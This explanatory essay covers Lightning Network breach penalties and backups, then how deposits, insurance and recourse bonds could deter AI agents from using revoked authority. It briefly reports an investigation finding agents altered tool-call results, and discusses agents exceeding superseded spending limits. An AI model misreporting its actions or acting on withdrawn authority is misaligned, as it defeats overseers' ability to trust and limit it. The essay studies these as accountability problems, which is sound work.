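Whether a miner accepts the bribe depends on its share of the total mining power. A miner with 1% has a one in a hundred chance of producing the block that collects the bribe, so it will give up Bob's fee today only for a bribe more than 100 times as large. *Bribe & Fork* gives the general condition that every rational miner waits if the bribe, minus ordinary fees, exceeds Bob's offer divided by the smallest miner's share. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025) accounts for the length of the delay. In one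 case, a 144-block delay resists bribery as long as the bribe is less than about 36 times the fee of the transaction under attack. In another, the limit is about 4 times the fee.

These ratios suggest that Bob can defend himself by offering a higher fee. Alice has no reason to offer miners more than b, the money she is trying to keep. If they demand 36 times Bob's fee, he is safe once he offers about 3% of b, but if they demand only 4 times, he must offer a quarter of it. He can afford either from the money he seizes, provided that his software raises the fee when a penalty transaction fails to confirm. An ordinary fee may be far too low. *MAD-HTLC* (2020) estimated that one Lightning channel with about 2.7 bitcoin at stake would have needed a fee 13,400 times the actual one to protect a timed payment against bribery. A bribe of a few dollars could have won tens of thousands. The paper also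 presents a version of Bitcoin's main software that accepts bribes, which took only about 150 lines of code.

These figures are calculations of what self-interested miners would do, not records of bribes. Hiring a watchtower doesn't remove the risk. *Thunderdome* (2025) notes that miners can censor a watchtower's transactions too, unless the watchtower is itself a miner, and that the defences proposed so far depend on assumptions about how mining power is distributed.

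Counting penalties on the blockchain isn't enough to calculate p because, as Kumar notes, an unpunished breach looks like an ordinary force close. Missed deadlines and late transactions show that p is below 1, but not by how much.

### Severity, probability and Becker's model

The condition for deterring Alice is a special case of the model in Gary Becker's 1968 article on the economics of crime, *Crime and Punishment*. In Becker's model, a person commits an offence if they expect to be better off than they would be by obeying the law. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, an offence that brings in b and carries a fine F with probability p is worth b − pF. The offence is unprofitable if this is no more than a, the value of obeying the law. In a Lightning channel the fine is b itself, which gives (1 − p)b ≤ a again.

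In Becker's model, a government can make up for weak detection with heavier fines, which cost less than more police. To deter cheating, the fine must be at least (b − a)/p. Suppose Alice has 1 unit now (a), once had 9 (b), and expects Bob to respond half the time (p). Deterring her would take a fine of 16, but Bob can take only the 9 that the old state pays her. The design already imposes the largest fine it can, so the parties have to change p and a instead. Watchtowers and longer delays raise p, and a reserve keeps a from falling too low.

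The p needed to deter Alice also depends on her attitude to risk. If everything she owns is in the channel and her satisfaction grows with the square root of her wealth, 1 unit for certain is worth as much to her as a one in three chance of 9 units. A p of 0.67 is then enough to deter her, instead of 0.89. Deterring someone who enjoys gambling would take a higher p than the formula gives.

The calculation also assumes that Alice knows the state is old. If her node publishes an old state by accident after a restore, even a p of 1 would not prevent the breach, because she never decided to cheat. It assumes that she values the money more than anything else she could gain by cheating, which may not be true of a competitor who wants to damage Bob's business. Finally, it assumes that the money is her own. If an employee runs the node but the employer owns the balance, the employer pays the penalty,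 which deters the employee only if the employer can pass on some of the loss.

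## Who has actually been penalised on Lightning?

Lightning nodes claimed about 950 penalties between January 2018 and October 2026, and nearly a third of them match one software bug. Kumar counted the penalties in the census of channel closes that supplied the fee figures above.

### Counting penalties on the blockchain

An outsider can count penalties because commitment transactions are recognisable. The specification fixes the first byte of both fields that hold the disguised state number, so Kumar searched every block for transactions that have those bytes in place and spend a two-party output. The search covered private (unannounced) channels as well as public ones and found 523,815 force closes with 1,346,588 outputs. For each output that had been spent, Kumar checked which spending condition was used. The revocation key has its own condition, which distinguishes penalties from ordinary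 withdrawals. Kumar also compared the public closes with a separately built index of the blockchain, and the two agreed in all 698,476 cases where a comparison was possible.

The 950 penalty transactions, about one for every 550 force closes, took 11.4 bitcoin in total. Until September 2026 a typical month had two, and the busiest, September 2018, had 61. Leaving aside one week in autumn 2026, penalties average about six a month, three times the typical figure, so a few busy months contributed much of the total.

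By mid-2019, the research arm of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX had already counted 241 penalties, CryptoGlobe (2019) reported. If Kumar's method counts the same transactions, more than a third of all penalties outside that one week date from Lightning's first year and a half. BitMEX warned that many of the 241 might not involve dishonesty, since people trying out the system sometimes owned both nodes. It had made five of them itself, on its own nodes.

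BitMEX valued those penalties at 2.22 bitcoin, but Bitcoin Magazine quotes it as cautioning that thieves had not necessarily tried to steal that much. A penalty also takes money that still belonged to whoever published the old channel state, so Kumar's total of 11.4 bitcoin may likewise exceed what anyone tried to steal.

### The wave of autumn 2026

Between 28 September and 5 October 2026, revoked commitment transactions from 306 private channels appeared on the blockchain. In every case, the other party claimed the penalty within 120 blocks, or about 20 hours. These cases account for most of the 321 penalties recorded in 2026, and Kumar found no other event like it since 2018.

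One of the 306 was an unrelated breach of an older channel. The other 305, involving 3.18 bitcoin, followed the same pattern. One funder opened all the channels and spliced each one, typically about five blocks later. A splice moves a channel's money into a new funding output, usually to add or withdraw some, while the channel stays open. About three blocks after the splice, the other party force closed the channel with a revoked state, and the funder collected the penalty.

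The transactions on both sides followed the conventions of Core Lightning, and the pattern matches a bug in that program. Core Lightning treats a splice as final, or "locked", once it is three blocks deep. A node that force closes after that should publish its latest commitment transaction, but the affected versions published the one that was current when the splice locked. If the parties had updated the channel since, the node had already revoked that transaction, and the other party could take its money. If not, the transaction was still current and the close was harmless. This explains why the revoked states all dated from just after a splice, and why another 90 such closes that week used the current state.

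Core Lightning's developers had released a corrected version on 19 September, nine days before the first of these breaches, and explained in the release notes that the fault could cost a node its channel funds. The nodes that lost money had apparently not upgraded.

The blockchain doesn't show why the other party closed each channel when it did, or whether the funder caused it. Opening hundreds of channels and splicing each within the hour is unusual. The funder may have been exploiting nodes that still had the bug, but may also have owned the nodes at both ends or run an automated service that triggered the bug by accident. If the funder did provoke the closes to collect the money, they used the penalty to steal it.

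### Whether the low count reflects deterrence

Kumar's count of 950 penalties leaves out unpunished breaches, so it is a lower limit on the number of breaches, except that it may count a penalty more than once if a node needed several transactions to collect it. Breaches are still probably rare. If they made up even 5% of force closes, there would have been about 26,000, and the victims would have failed to punish roughly 96% of them. Lightning software claims penalties automatically, so a failure rate that high would be surprising, although no one has measured the real rate.

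The rarity of breaches could mean that the penalty deters cheating, or that few people wanted to cheat in the first place. Standard software is meant to publish the latest state, so a would-be thief has to alter the program or deliberately load old data. Many users also deal with a wallet company that has a reputation to protect. In 2026, force closes of channels outside Kumar's list of public channels outnumbered those of channels on it by 3.4 to one. Nearly all of the unlisted channels were private, and private channels often connect a mobile wallet to the company that provides it.

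Telling the two explanations apart would require a comparison with channels that have a weaker penalty. Lightning has almost none, because, as Bitcoin Optech notes, the parties can't raise or lower the penalty. Another test would be to check whether thefts, unlike accidents, cluster among parties with little left to lose, as they should if the deterrence condition governs behaviour. But after a penalty, the blockchain shows only the old state. The latest state remains private, so an outsider can't see how much the publisher gave up.

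### Restoring an old backup

Some breaches are accidental. Suppose Alice's disk fails and she restores her node from a week-old copy. The copy includes a complete commitment transaction that she has since revoked, but no record of the revocation, much as an AI agent's snapshot may include a permission that its operator has since withdrawn. If her node force closes the channel, it publishes that old transaction, which its records list as current. Bob's node then takes her money, just as it would if she had cheated deliberately.

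An accident of this kind can easily cost more than a failed theft, because a thief waits until she has little left to lose, whereas a disk can fail when Alice's balance is large. If Alice has 9 of the channel's 10 units and her restored node publishes a state in which she had only 1, she would be 8 units worse off even if Bob did nothing, and she loses all 9 when his node claims the penalty.

Bitcoin Optech calls these leftover states "toxic waste" because an intruder who obtains Alice's backups could also use them to make her forfeit her funds. It notes that this conflicts with the usual aim of making software easy to back up and restore. LN-Symmetry, a proposed design in which later states override earlier ones, would avoid this hazard.

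Frequent copying doesn't solve the problem. A Bitcoin Optech newsletter on backups explains that a channel's state may have changed milliseconds before a drive fails. Core Lightning's *Backup your wallet* discourages snapshots of the node's database for this reason and recommends replicating it in real time. Lightning Labs' *Recovery* tells LND users to copy the channel database regularly but not to rely on the copies for recovery. It also recommends good solid-state drives, because LND's heavy reading and writing can wear out storage faster than other programs do.

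What Alice can do after a failure depends on which records she still has.

| What Alice still has | When it goes out of date | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The wallet's seed, from which it derives her keys | Never | Collect her share once Bob has closed the channel |
| A static channel backup | When she opens or closes a channel | Ask Bob to close the channel now, then collect her share |
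| An old copy of the channel database | At the next payment | Punish Bob if he publishes a state he revoked before she made the copy |
| A backup stored with Bob | At the next payment, unless her node sends him a new one | Resume the channel, if Bob returns the latest version |
| A live replica of the database | If replication fails | Resume the channel |

### Proving that a node is behind

The first safeguard is a check that two nodes make whenever they reconnect. Under *02 peer protocol*, Bob's node sends the number of the next revocation it expects from Alice and the last secret she revealed, the same secret that would let him punish her. Suppose her restored records end at state 100, but Bob sends the secret for state 140. Her node can calculate that secret from its own seed. A match proves that her records are out of date, because Bob could not have the secret unless she had revoked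 state 140.

Once Alice's node has this proof, the specification forbids it from publishing its commitment transaction. It should instead send an error message to ask Bob to close the channel with his current version, which pays Alice her proper share. Bob's node should wait for that message before closing, because Alice may have a more recent backup and be able to restart from it.

This works only if Alice's node reconnects before it publishes anything, and only if Bob's node is online and honest. Bob can prove that Alice is behind, but he can't prove that she is up to date, because he might be withholding a later secret. If her message arrives first and shows that her records end at state 100, he can send her the secret for state 99, which he also has, and act as if state 100 were current. Her node would detect nothing wrong, and if she later published state 100, he could take all her money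 in the channel.

Software can go further and refuse to run on stale data. *Alternate strategies for outdated commitments*, a discussion among developers of Eclair, another Lightning program, considers a node that stops when it finds its channel state outdated. One reviewer asked what an operator should do if the node stops and the backup is already the most recent one available. Stopping gives the operator time to look for better data, but if none exists, restarting won't help and the other party still has to close the channel. The reviewer also saw a case for nodes no longer always publishing their own commitment transaction when they receive an error from another node. Publishing it is dangerous for a node whose records are old.

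If the Core Lightning bug caused the losses in autumn 2026, none of these checks would have prevented them. Those nodes published an older state even though they had lost no data and had the current state available.

### Asking the other party to close

If Alice has no channel records she can trust, she can wait for Bob to close the channel. He will eventually want his money back, and the penalty gives him a reason to close with the latest state. A static channel backup lets her avoid the wait. It is a small file that identifies her channels and the nodes at the other end, so it changes only when she opens or closes a channel. LND encrypts the file with the node's own key, and Alice also needs her seed to use it. Core Lightning's *lightning-emergencyrecover* describes a command that uses a similar file to reconnect to the other nodes and get them to close.

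This recovers the money but ends the channel. It also depends on Bob, which is why Core Lightning's documentation calls it a last resort. If Bob has lost his records too, or has disappeared for good, the backup can't recover the channel's current state.

When Alice asks for help, Bob also learns that she may have lost her records. Bitcoin Optech's *Static channel backups* calls this "advertising weakness", because Bob might respond by publishing an old state in which he had a larger balance. Alice can't punish him if she has lost the secret for that state.

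The penalty still gives Alice some protection, because Bob doesn't know what she has lost. If she has a copy of her database from state 100, it includes his secrets for every earlier state, and she can punish him for publishing any of those states, but not one from the gap between her copy and the present. A watchtower that has been receiving penalty packages can cover that gap, even if she has lost all her own data. If Bob has 4 units now and had 8 in the old state, the deterrence condition above implies that cheating costs him money on average if he thinks the chance of punishment is above one half.

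In the usual procedure, Bob closes with a commitment transaction. Kumar found that these force closes cost two to six times as much in fees as cooperative closes, in which both parties sign a single closing transaction. Alice might prefer a cooperative close, but no penalty applies to it. If Bob proposed one based on an old balance and she had lost her records, she could not tell that the balance was old or punish him afterwards.

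Bitcoin Optech describes a way around this proposed by the developer Lloyd Fournier. At every reconnection, Bob would send Alice an encrypted closing transaction. She could either decrypt it and close the channel, or prove that she couldn't decrypt it, in which case Bob could safely keep using the channel. Bob would not learn that she had lost anything until he had already given her what she needed. Fournier also suggested deriving channel keys so that Alice could search the public list of Lightning nodes for the ones she had channels with. She would then need no static backup, though the search would miss channels with nodes that aren't on the list.

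### Storing the backup with the other party

Alice could keep the channel open if she had its latest state, and Bob is well placed to store that for her because he takes part in every update. With peer storage, her node sends Bob's node a small encrypted backup, replaces it frequently, and gets it back when they reconnect. According to Bitcoin Optech's *Peer storage*, developers added this optional service to the specification in 2025. Eclair and LDK, a toolkit for building Lightning wallets, have implemented it, and Core Lightning uses it for channel backups by default.

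Encryption stops Bob from reading the backup, but he could still keep earlier versions and return one of those. If Alice relied on it and published an old state, he could take her whole balance. Her simplest defence is to request the backup every time she reconnects and compare it with her own records while she still has them. Bitcoin Optech reports that the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd recommended this in 2023. If Bob ever returned an old version, Alice would close the channel, and he would lose the fees on her future payments.

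The more likely Bob thinks it is that Alice has lost her data, the less this deters him. Let q be that probability, v the amount he could take from her, and h the future fees he would lose if she caught him. Cheating pays on average if qv > (1 − q)h. If he could take $1,000 and expects only $5 in fees, it pays when q is above about 0.5%. The probability may well be lower than that if she reconnects after an hour, but higher if she has been offline for a month.

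### A penalty for returning an old backup

Thomas Voegtlin, who develops the Electrum wallet, proposed giving Bob more to lose. As Bitcoin Optech describes the mechanism, Alice numbers and signs each version of her backup, and Bob signs the version number and the current time in reply. When he returns a backup, he must sign its number and the time again.

Suppose Bob signed for version 140 on Monday. If he returns version 100 on Friday with a fresh signature, he has signed a lower number at a later time. An honest server with intact records would never do this, so the two signatures are proof of fraud. Voegtlin wanted to add a spending condition to the channel that would let anyone with Alice's key and such a proof take all the money in it. This would have required two instructions that Bitcoin did not then have. As an alternative, he suggested that Bob lock up a deposit on another blockchain,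 or stake only his public reputation.

If Alice really has lost her data, she can't prove anything, because she has lost the earlier signature too. She is protected only as long as Bob can't tell a real loss from a test. In the full proposal, reproduced below a reply from Teinturier (2023), her node therefore never sends the first message on reconnecting. Bob might also resend his old signature for version 100 with its original date, which creates no contradiction. Alice would notice that the date was too old and disconnect. Her node must not then force close automatically, because a node without its records couldn't do the same, and Bob would learn from the difference whether she still had her data.

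The proposal also covers what happens if Alice restores her wallet on a new phone while the old one is still running. If the old phone receives a version number higher than its own, it should disconnect, so that only one device uses the channel.

Teinturier thought the penalty was unnecessary because a mobile wallet can check the backup each time it connects, as the Phoenix wallet already did. He also thought it was dangerous. In his view, storing backups should be a best-effort service, and an unreliable mobile connection could put the two sides out of sync without anyone cheating. If Bob restored his server from an old copy after a failure, it might also return an outdated backup with today's date. Alice could then take all the funds in the channel because of an accident much like the one the scheme was meant to protect her from.

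Todd (2023), in *Resumable channels using OP_CHECKSIGFROMSTACK*, replied that a hard penalty might suit a paid service, where customers clearly expect the backup to work. Another participant, ghost43, argued that the penalty would be most useful with anonymous nodes, which have no reputation to lose, and suggested that Alice could store Bob's backup on the same terms. Voegtlin (2023) considered his idea more a theoretical discussion than a concrete proposal, given the missing instructions. The developers reached no clear conclusion.

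## What would a breach penalty for an AI agent consist of?

An operator could forfeit a deposit if its agent acted on superseded authority, much as a Lightning user who publishes an old balance forfeits the money in the channel. Existing systems contain only parts of such a scheme, so the full design has to be reasoned out.

A deposit locked to back a promise is a commitment device, a mechanism that enforces commitments. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that such devices could help agents cooperate, because rational parties sometimes fail to cooperate when they can't make credible commitments. Many existing devices, such as legal contracts, rely on threats in the physical world or on social norms, and agents based on language models may not respond to these reliably. Chan and colleagues expect more in the short term from smart contracts, programs on a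 blockchain that move money automatically when set conditions are met. But a smart contract can't enforce an agreement about the outside world without a reliable digital source of information about it. Users can also get around some devices. For example, if the commitment is trained into the agent's model, the user can shut the agent down, whereas a deposit stays locked even if the agent stops running.

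Developers already use payment channels for agents, but only to handle payments. *ERC-8203*, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, covers conditional channel payments between agents, such as those that depend on an outside service confirming a fact. Its proposer considers agents natural channel users because they are always online and can sign automatically. A revised draft ties each conditional payment to the latest valid state of the channel, so that nobody can settle an outdated one. Celer Network's *Off-Chain Availability Problem* explains that agents using its AgentPay system must keep their latest channel states available in case the other party starts a dispute. Both projects deal with old balances but not old permissions.

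### The parts and their counterparts

Suppose a company hires an outside operator to run a purchasing agent. At first the agent may place orders of up to $10,000, but the company later cuts the limit to $1,000. The operator earns commission from suppliers and would make $3,000 from one more large order. If suppliers still honour the old limit, the company could try to deter that order with a penalty made up of the parts in this table.

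| In a Lightning channel | For the purchasing agent | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment transactions | Signed, numbered grants of authority: grant 6 allows $10,000 and grant 7 allows $1,000 | Only one commitment transaction can take effect, but an agent can use a grant repeatedly |
| Revocation secret | The operator's signed acknowledgement that grant 7 replaces grant 6 | The secret lets the victim take the money, while the acknowledgement is only evidence |
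| Channel balance | A deposit from the operator | The parties have to choose its size |
| Blockchain | A record of the agent's actions | The record can omit or misstate an action |
| The other party or a watchtower | The company, a supplier or a hired watcher | Orders may be private, so a watcher may not see them |
| Spending condition for the revocation key | A rule for forfeiting the deposit | Someone may have to interpret what the agent did |
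| Seizure of the old balance | Forfeiture of the deposit | The agent's act may have effects that no forfeit undoes |

The biggest gap is that forfeiting a deposit doesn't reverse what the agent has done. Bob's penalty takes back everything Alice gained. But when the purchasing agent places a $10,000 order, the supplier ships the goods and the operator collects its commission. The company can take the deposit afterwards, but it still has the goods and the operator keeps the $3,000.

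### Replacing one grant with another

The company would sign each grant, which would state its number, its limit and the agent it covers. Each new grant must have a higher number than the last. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) requires an organisation that returns to an earlier policy to republish it under a new number. If the company later restored the $10,000 limit, it would issue grant 8 and leave grant 6 revoked. In Lightning, a channel that returns to an old balance also does so in a new state with a new secret.

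Revocation is harder to copy. In Lightning, the party who holds the old state revokes it, and *LeanDY* (2026), which models the mechanism for computer-checked proofs, treats the revealed key as proof of good faith. The person who revokes an agent's authority is usually the one who granted it. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for signed mandates, the principal (the person or company for whom the agent acts) signs the revocation and sends it to the checkpoints that approve the agent's actions, without needing the operator's signature. This is enough to block an action, but to justify a penalty the principal should also be able to show that the operator knew about the revocation.

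A signed acknowledgement would show this. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the control point that the agent's acts pass through similarly acknowledges each revocation. But an operator has little reason to sign a document that puts its deposit at risk. Alice gives up her old state because Bob won't hand over the goods until she does. The company would need similar leverage, such as withholding the fee until the operator signs. Or the operator could agree at the outset that any notice posted in a shared log takes effect after an hour, with no further signature needed.

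The acknowledgement binds the operator but not the supplier. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that under common law, revocation ends an agent's actual authority but not its ostensible authority (the authority others reasonably believe it has). If the company presented the agent as authorised to spend $10,000, a supplier who deals with the agent in good faith and hasn't heard of the cut can still hold the company to the order. Unlike Bitcoin's nodes, a supplier who has been notified can refuse an old grant, so the company has good reason to tell suppliers as well as the operator.

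### Proving that the agent broke the limit

Some deposits are easy to enforce because the breach itself produces the proof. On most blockchains where validators lock deposits and sign new blocks, a validator's signatures on two conflicting blocks are enough proof, according to *Too Late to Slash* (2026). *Improving the Security of lArk OOR Channels with Equivocation Bonds* (ademan, 2026) proposes a similar, separate bond for Ark, a Bitcoin payment system. If a signer assigned the same funds twice, the conflicting signatures would prove it on the blockchain.

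Two signatures would not be enough to prove a breach by the purchasing agent. An order under grant 6 was legitimate until grant 7 replaced it, so the company must also prove that the order came after grant 7. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a $50,000 trade that is waiting on a blockchain when the agent's owner revokes its right to trade. The system holds each trade for 64 blocks, and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. If the owner revokes the right 5 blocks after the agent submits the trade, the revocation is final by block 25 and the trade fails. If she waits until block 50, the revocation is not final until about block 70, and the trade may go through first. A penalty scheme would have to specify whether such a trade, which the agent submitted while still authorised, counts as a breach.

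The operator could avoid relying on clocks by numbering its orders without gaps. Suppose it acknowledges that order 412 was the last under grant 6. If the agent then signs order 413 under grant 6, that order and the acknowledgement together prove the breach. If the operator backdates the new order by numbering it 400, the new order conflicts with the original order 400. This works only if the company has a complete record of the first 412 orders and the supplier discloses the new one.

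Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a more general system for keeping such records. An agent's provider registers a promise, such as never to make a payment above a cap, and locks a reserve in a smart contract to back it. A user who spots a violation posts a bond and files a claim. An independent verifier then checks the agent's record against the promise. If the claim succeeds, the user gets the bond back plus a fixed payout; otherwise, the provider keeps the bond.

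Hua and colleagues' design uses separate software to record each tool call instead of relying on the agent's own account. They cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR in which agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Before a call runs, the software signs a fingerprint of it and waits for the user's program to store that signature. Afterwards, it signs another fingerprint that covers the result. The provider keeps the full record, since it may contain private data, and must produce it within three days of a claim. If the record is missing or doesn't match the fingerprints, the user wins, so a provider gains nothing by hiding evidence of a breach.

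This protection works only if the provider installs the recorder honestly and sends every action through it. The recorder is also limited to what each tool reports. If the agent places an order through a general-purpose command line, the record will contain the command but may not show how much the agent spent.

Hua and colleagues tested their checks on recorded runs from three sets of agent tasks. The checks detected 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained violations and raised false alarms in 6.7% of the 298 that did not. They detected more than 90% of runs where the violation was a successful attack, such as a transfer to an attacker's account, but only 16% to 19% of runs with violations in customer-service tasks. Much of the evidence in those tasks, including customers' consent, was in ordinary conversation. After the researchers made agents record such information as structured data, the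 checks detected 79.8% of all runs with violations and raised false alarms in 7.4% of clean runs. A spending limit suits this approach because a payment tool can record the amount and supplier directly.

However, the system doesn't fully handle superseded authority. A provider can't edit a registered promise, so to cut the limit it would have to register a new promise with a $1,000 cap and retire the old one. If it didn't, a $9,000 order would still satisfy the registered promise. The company would need an original agreement under which each new grant automatically changes the cap that the verifier applies.

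### Who watches and who judges

Like Bob, the company has good reason to watch for breaches, and can do so by checking its invoices. Other parties could help. The Olas project, for example, runs agents as several parallel instances. According to its *Threat model* documentation, each operator locks a deposit for every instance it runs. If one instance catches another misbehaving, it can submit a fraud proof, and the offender's operator loses its deposit.

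It also matters who receives the money. In Hua and colleagues' system, one reserve covers every user, so a provider who knows how to trigger a violation could do so in its own sessions and claim the money before its real users do. Hua and colleagues note that everyone would see that the reserve had been drained, which would damage the provider's reputation. Lightning avoids this because Alice's penalty can go only to Bob. A deposit for the purchasing agent should likewise be payable only to the company.

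Some proposals also make the penalty depend on fault. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that agents post a bond before they take on high-consequence tasks. They would forfeit it to the harmed party or an insurance pool if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. Such an overseer could spare an operator whose agent accidentally used an old grant after a restore, whereas Lightning penalises accidents and theft alike. But any operator could then claim that a breach was an accident, and the outcome would depend on how well the overseer could tell whether the claim was true.

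### How large the deposit must be

Let g be what the operator gains by using the old limit, p the probability that it is caught and penalised, and D the deposit. The operator keeps the gain in either case, so by the same reasoning as in Becker's model, the breach is unprofitable if

D ≥ g/p.

In the example, the gain is $3,000. If the operator is caught with probability 0.6, the deposit must be at least 3,000/0.6, or $5,000.

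If the company could also recover the gain when it caught the operator, the condition would be (1 − p)g ≤ pD. A deposit of $2,000 would then be enough, because returning the commission would account for the other $3,000 of the $5,000 the operator has to lose when caught. The table compares the two cases at other probabilities.

| Probability of being caught | Smallest deposit if the operator keeps the $3,000 | Smallest deposit if the company recovers it |
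|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $3,333 | $333 |
| 0.6 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.3 | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| 0.1 | $30,000 | $27,000 |

Recovering the gain from a breach greatly reduces the deposit needed when detection is reliable, but makes little difference when most breaches go undetected. An agent's deposit has one advantage over a Lightning penalty, which is that an operator can agree to a deposit several times larger than the order it is meant to deter, whereas Bob can never take more than the channel contains.

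The gain has to include everything the operator can make before the penalty takes effect. If the agent could place four large orders before anyone checked, the operator would gain $12,000 and the deposit would have to be $20,000. The company may not know how large the commission is either. It could cautiously assume that the operator gains at most an order's full $10,000 value, which would require a deposit of about $16,700 for one order.

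False alarms raise the required deposit further because they make honesty less rewarding. If an honest operator loses the deposit with probability q, the condition becomes D ≥ g/(p − q). At the average rates Hua and colleagues measured (63.6% detection and 6.7% false alarms), the deposit would be about $5,300. It would be over $18,000 at the 16.3% detection rate of one model on the customer-service tasks, where the checks raised no false alarms. These calculations assume that someone files a claim every time the checks would find a violation. If users miss some breaches, p is lower and the deposit must be larger.

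A deposit that deters the operator may not fully compensate the company. In a Lightning channel, Alice's gain from an old balance equals Bob's loss, so the same money can both deter Alice and compensate Bob. In the purchasing example, the operator gains $3,000, but the company loses $6,000 if it pays $10,000 for goods it can resell for $4,000. A $5,000 deposit would make the breach unprofitable on average but leave the company $1,000 short. To deter the operator and fully compensate the company, the deposit has to cover the company's loss or the amount needed for deterrence, whichever is larger.

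If capital costs 8% a year, locking up a $5,000 deposit costs the operator $400 a year, which it will probably try to recover through its fees. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of markets for AI agents, finds that a larger deposit usually reduces the temptation to cheat but can increase it if the money is expensive enough to tie up. An operator that stays honest has to keep paying that cost, so cheating and leaving with the gain becomes relatively more attractive.

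### Why the deposit must be separate from the agent's authority

Threatening to withdraw an agent's remaining authority is least effective as a substitute for a deposit immediately after a cut, because the cut reduces what the agent can lose and increases what it can gain by going back to its earlier authority. Suppose permission to place $1,000 orders is worth $400 to the operator. Losing it with probability 0.6 costs the operator $240 on average, while using the old limit gains it $3,000. The operator is in the same position as a channel party whose balance has fallen from 9.9 units to 0.1.

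The size of the deposit should therefore depend on the broadest old grant of authority that someone might still honour. The whole deposit should stay locked until nobody would honour that grant, even if the agent's authority is cut in the meantime.

Some proposals for agent deposits would fail this test in the purchasing example. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) assigns agents to tiers with different budgets and suggests that an agent could forfeit a bond when it drops to a lower tier or violates a contract. An agent that loses its whole bond on demotion has no bond left to deter it from using its former tier's budget. In *Quantifying Trust* (2026), an agent locks collateral for a particular job and may lose it for a failure such as an unauthorised transfer. The agent gets the collateral back if the job succeeds, but an old grant could remain usable long after that. Hua and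 colleagues make providers wait 30 days after retiring a promise before they can withdraw the reserve. That delay would protect the company only if every supplier stopped accepting grant 6 within that time.

### Recourse, a deposit that pays for failed actions

The Recourse protocol, proposed in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), uses a deposit to cover damage that an agent's own software can't fully repair after a permitted action goes wrong. It divides actions into three classes. Reversible actions, such as changes to a file with saved versions, need no payout because software can undo them. Compensable actions cause a limited, measurable loss that the deposit can cover, such as deleting too many database records and restoring most of them from a backup. Excluded actions, which include leaking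 data, making irreversible transfers and causing physical effects, cause harm that the parties can't reliably repair or limit in advance, so Recourse leaves these actions to strict controls such as human approval.

Before the agent acts, the operator registers a contract that specifies the type of action, the data or systems it may affect, the recovery method, the losses covered and a formula for the payout. The operator also locks a deposit large enough for the maximum payout. After the action, software signs an "effect receipt" that records the state before and after. If something has gone wrong, the recovery method runs before any payout, and a signed "recovery receipt" records what it restored and what was still missing. The contract calculates the payout from these two receipts, so the deposit pays only for the remaining loss.

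How a claim proceeds depends on who can vouch for the receipts.

| Evidence | How Recourse handles the claim |
|---|---|
| Anyone can check it by replaying the action from public data | Pays unless someone challenges the claim |
| The provider of the database or other service signed it | Pays unless someone challenges the claim |
| Only the operator's own software signed it | Sends the claim to arbitration |
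| The claimant's account is the only evidence | Applies the default rule in the contract |

Watchers in Recourse mainly guard against false claims, such as exaggerated losses, and they have to risk their own money. Let b be the claimant's bond, γb the bond that a challenger must post, and c the cost of inspecting the claim. A challenger who wins receives b, and one who loses forfeits γb. If w is the chance of winning, a challenge is worth wb − (1 − w)γb − c on average, so a rational watcher challenges only if

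w ≥ (γ + c/b)/(1 + γ).

With equal bonds of $100 and an inspection cost of $10, the watcher must be at least 55% confident of a breach to break even on a challenge. If inspection costs $60, the threshold rises to 80%. Halving the watcher's bond lowers the 55% threshold to 40%, but makes frivolous challenges cheaper. A Lightning watchtower doesn't face this uncertainty, because it can verify whether a published state has been revoked.

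Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design mainly in a simulation of an agent working on a PostgreSQL database, with deliberately introduced failures. The contract capped each payout at $1,000 and required a $10,000 deposit. Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8% (95% confidence interval ±12.6 percentage points, across ten sets of random conditions) compared with a system that only checked permissions and repaired what it could.

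Payouts account for only part of that reduction. In one configuration, the simpler system left 5,000 units of harm (a unit being one deleted row) and Recourse left 2,470. Recourse paid for 1,198 of the 2,530 units of difference and prevented the other 1,332 by refusing some actions that the simpler system allowed. An ordinary escrow run by a single company achieved the same result under the same rules. The blockchain prevents the operator and the escrow company from withholding a payout, but this measure of harm doesn't capture that benefit.

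In the simulation, when claimants exaggerated their losses and no watcher challenged them, uncompensated harm was about five times as high as when everyone cooperated. The deposit covered up to eight simultaneous failures, but not sixteen. In separate trials with real software on the researchers' own machines, only the operator's side signed the receipts, so the resulting claims would have gone to arbitration. The trials therefore didn't show that outside services can supply the evidence needed for automatic payment.

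Recourse is designed to compensate for failed actions, not to stop an agent from reverting to superseded authority. In the purchasing example, it would probably pay nothing. If the operator had registered a new contract with the $1,000 limit, a $10,000 order would fall outside the contract's scope, and Recourse doesn't pay for such actions. If the old contract were still in force, the order would be permitted, and the company could claim only if something else went wrong. Under either contract, Recourse would not cover an irreversible payment to the supplier.

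## Does a penalty work on an agent restored to an earlier state?

A deposit held outside the agent survives a restore, so the company can still collect it. Whether the deposit prevents a breach depends on who knows that the agent's authority has changed. Suppose the purchasing agent resumes from a snapshot taken under grant 6, which allowed orders of up to $10,000. The agent has no record of grant 7, which cut the limit to $1,000. The operator who restored it may know about the cut or may have overlooked it.

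### What a restore puts back

A restore puts back only what lies inside the recovery boundary, so the result can mix states from different times. Wu and colleagues write that a safe restore must preserve "execution continuity", meaning that the states, decisions, assumptions and past effects an agent carries across the restore fit together as they would in a valid, uninterrupted run. Even restoring a perfectly accurate snapshot can break this continuity. Wu and colleagues identified five ways this happens and measured how often each occurred.

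| What goes wrong | How it might affect the purchasing agent | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The snapshot omits part of the agent's own state | Its notes record that it checked an order file, but the file has reverted to an unchecked version | 67.2% |
| The snapshot combines parts saved at different moments | Its conversation includes an approval for changes that the saved order file lacks | 28.2% |
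| The saved state no longer matches the outside world | It remembers a $10,000 limit that the company has since cut | 11.4% |
| The agent decides differently the second time | It picks another supplier but relies on the approval for the first | 67.7% |
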